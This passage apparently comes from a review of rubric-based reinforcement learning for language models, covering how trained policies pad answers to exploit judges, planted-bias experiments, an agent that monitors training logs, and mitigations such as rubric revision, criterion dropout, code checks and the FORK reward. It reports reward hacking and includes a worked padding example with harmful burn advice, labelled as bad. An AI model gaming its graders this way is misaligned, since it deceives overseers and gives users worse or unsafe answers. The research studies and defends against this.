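The second problem appeared even with the strong judge. After the medical training, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. Excluding ties left 432 questions, and on 70% of those, adding the rubric changed the panel's choice from the starting model to the trained one.

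The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without a rubric. It did the same for the two models' answers to HealthBench questions.

| Quality | *RubricHub*, before training | *RubricHub*, after | HealthBench, before training | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
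| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. A presence-based criterion is met when the answer includes something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an absence-based criterion is met when the answer avoids something, such as an error or an invented detail. In a sample of 12,956 criteria from *RubricHub*, presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones for 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

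Suppose the rubric for the burn question has only presence-based criteria, worth 16 points in total. The policy starts with "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. Get medical help if it is bigger than your hand, or if the skin looks white or charred." This earns 9 points, 5 for the water and 4 for the signs that need medical help. Four more sentences earn the other 7 points.

| Added sentence | Criterion | Points | Effect on the answer |
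|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctors class burns as first, second or third degree." | Mentions the degrees of burn | 2 | True, but no help to someone standing at a tap |
| "Complications can include infection, scarring and shock." | Lists possible complications | 2 | True, but alarming for a small burn |
| "To prevent infection, drain any blisters with a clean needle." | Discusses preventing infection | 2 | Bad advice |
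| "Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action." | Advises consulting a provider first | 1 | Delays the cooling |

The score rises from 9/16 (0.56) to 1.00, and the judge has made no mistakes. The last criterion closely follows one that Mahmoud and colleagues give as an example of a safety disclaimer. Here it contradicts the most important advice, though it may suit a question about starting a new medicine. The longer answer is 62 words, so it would also stay within the 150-word limit in the original burn rubric.

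Longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. As answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This evidence is correlational, and each of the four runs used a single random seed, so it doesn't prove that presence-based criteria caused the decline.

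The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but the panel without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of HealthBench questions, excluding ties. Presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench too. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench with answers that strong judges like less. This complicates some of the evidence for rubric training, since several of the methods described earlier rely heavily on that benchmark.

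The decline was milder on HealthBench questions, which may be because answers to them grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on *RubricHub*. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder decline to the greater weight of absence-based criteria in HealthBench. That weight can't explain the ratings in the table, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the panel didn't use them when rating answers.

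### How far to trust the judges without a rubric

The panel without a rubric still had instructions to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score. It was also told to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The rating for factual correctness depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer would get a lower rating even with the same error rate. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they bias the comparison against long, list-like answers. A judge with a more neutral prompt might have preferred the starting model less often.

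People haven't confirmed the overall preferences either. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the panel with medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 on medical answers and 80.1 on science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been right.

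The closest human evidence favours rubric training overall, because the experts in Goel and colleagues' study mostly preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans. But that training also penalised long plans, which would have limited padding. The direction of the changes Mahmoud and colleagues found is believable, particularly for length and relevance. How much worse the answers became depends on how much a reader minds extra material.

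### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the original score separately.

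The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when good answers tended to have the rewarded feature early in training, presumably because training reinforced both together. On health questions, a policy trained without a planted bias improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1.

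Wang and colleagues then gave a language model agent the training logs, without the original scores or any information about the bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for patterns and narrowed down when they began. It found the problem in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the problem in three of the six. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The experiments also used one small policy and one planted bias at a time, whereas a real judge may have many weaker biases that overlap.

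### Changing the criteria

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes adding criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with a reference policy's. If the current policy had begun to recommend draining blisters, the comparison could produce a criterion against doing so. The paper reports improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a related step in which a model widens a saturated penalty to catch subtler forms of the same fault. For example, a penalty for telling readers to pop blisters might be widened to cover advice to "gently drain" them.

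Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift from their original purpose and depend increasingly on the judge.

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and still gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. After up to seven rounds of revision, a judge using the rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. However,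 the bad answers are a language model's guesses, and a policy may find different weaknesses over hundreds of training steps.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave each rubric's wording unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at every training step, to make any one shortcut less reliable. They score all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the answers against the full rubrics.

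| Training | Medical, highest score | Medical, late average | Science, highest score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at every step | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half ignored at each step | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The highest scores hardly changed, so a developer who could afford to run the stronger judge every 20 steps might do as well by keeping the highest-scoring version of the policy. Both judges used the rubrics, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers that meet the criteria but are worse.

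### Code checks and hidden answers

When a criterion has an exact target, a program can do part of the judge's work. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. For the criterion "recommends cool running water for 20 minutes", a model would extract the number of minutes from the answer and a program would compare it with 20. The model isn't shown the target, because it might then report "20" for an answer that gives no time. It isn't shown the image either, because it might solve the problem itself and report its own solution as the policy's. A judge scores the criteria that a program can't check.

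The method, called RLR³, also separates essential criteria from additional ones. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of 0, so extra sentences can't make up for leaving out the cool water.

Yu and colleagues tested the scorer on 1,000 deliberately flawed answers and on ordinary ones, removing one safeguard at a time. The middle three columns show how often the scorer gave the flawed answers undeserved credit.

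| Scorer | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Can view the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Can view the target | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No checking program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the benefit, because accuracy was slightly higher without the checking program. Each safeguard modestly reduced undeserved credit, but the full scorer still accepted 18.0% of the attempts to fool it.

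Across 15 benchmarks, policies trained with RLR³ averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The whole reward differed between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed. Many of the questions also had a known answer, so a program could check far more of the criteria than it could for open-ended medical advice.

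### Penalising what doesn't belong

Adding criteria for what an answer should leave out is the obvious response to rubrics that mostly reward what it includes, and has had mixed results so far. Viswanathan and colleagues needed a universal requirement to stop their policy from writing overviews instead of answers, but penalties lowered the HealthBench score in Li and colleagues' experiments. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instead forbid a rubric that only checks whether things are mentioned, and ask for criteria about whether the parts of an answer support one another.

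Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, check every sentence instead of listing faults. A judge decides whether each sentence is necessary and whether it is correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. If the two count equally, the reward, called FORK, is

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The two-sentence burn answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, so its reward is 0.72. Adding the two true sentences about degrees and complications raises recall to 0.81 and the reward to 0.90. Adding the two sentences of harmful advice as well raises recall to 1, but if the judge marks both as incorrect, precision drops to 4/6 and the reward falls to 0.80. The policy would learn to leave out the harmful advice but keep the two useless sentences, because FORK treats a sentence as necessary if it contributes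 enough to meeting the criteria. FORK can therefore remove repetition and material unrelated to the criteria, but not padding that helps meet them.

After training on *RubricHub*'s medical questions with ordinary rubric scores, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat its untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.0% after training with FORK. On HealthBench questions, FORK raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%. Rubric coverage stayed about the same. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, which favours concise answers with few false claims, as FORK does. Ryu and colleagues report that the FORK-trained model still beat the untrained one under other judging prompts. They also found that training with ordinary rubric scores made policies worse at meeting absence-based criteria, even when new criteria were added during training, while FORK made them better.

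A separate overall score, like the one Mu and colleagues combined with their rules, could also catch padding that the rubric rewards, but only if it has enough weight. Suppose an overall judge gives the short burn answer 0.9 and the padded one 0.4. If the overall and rubric scores count equally, the short answer wins by 0.73 to 0.70. If the rubric counts for 60%, the padded answer wins by 0.76 to 0.70.
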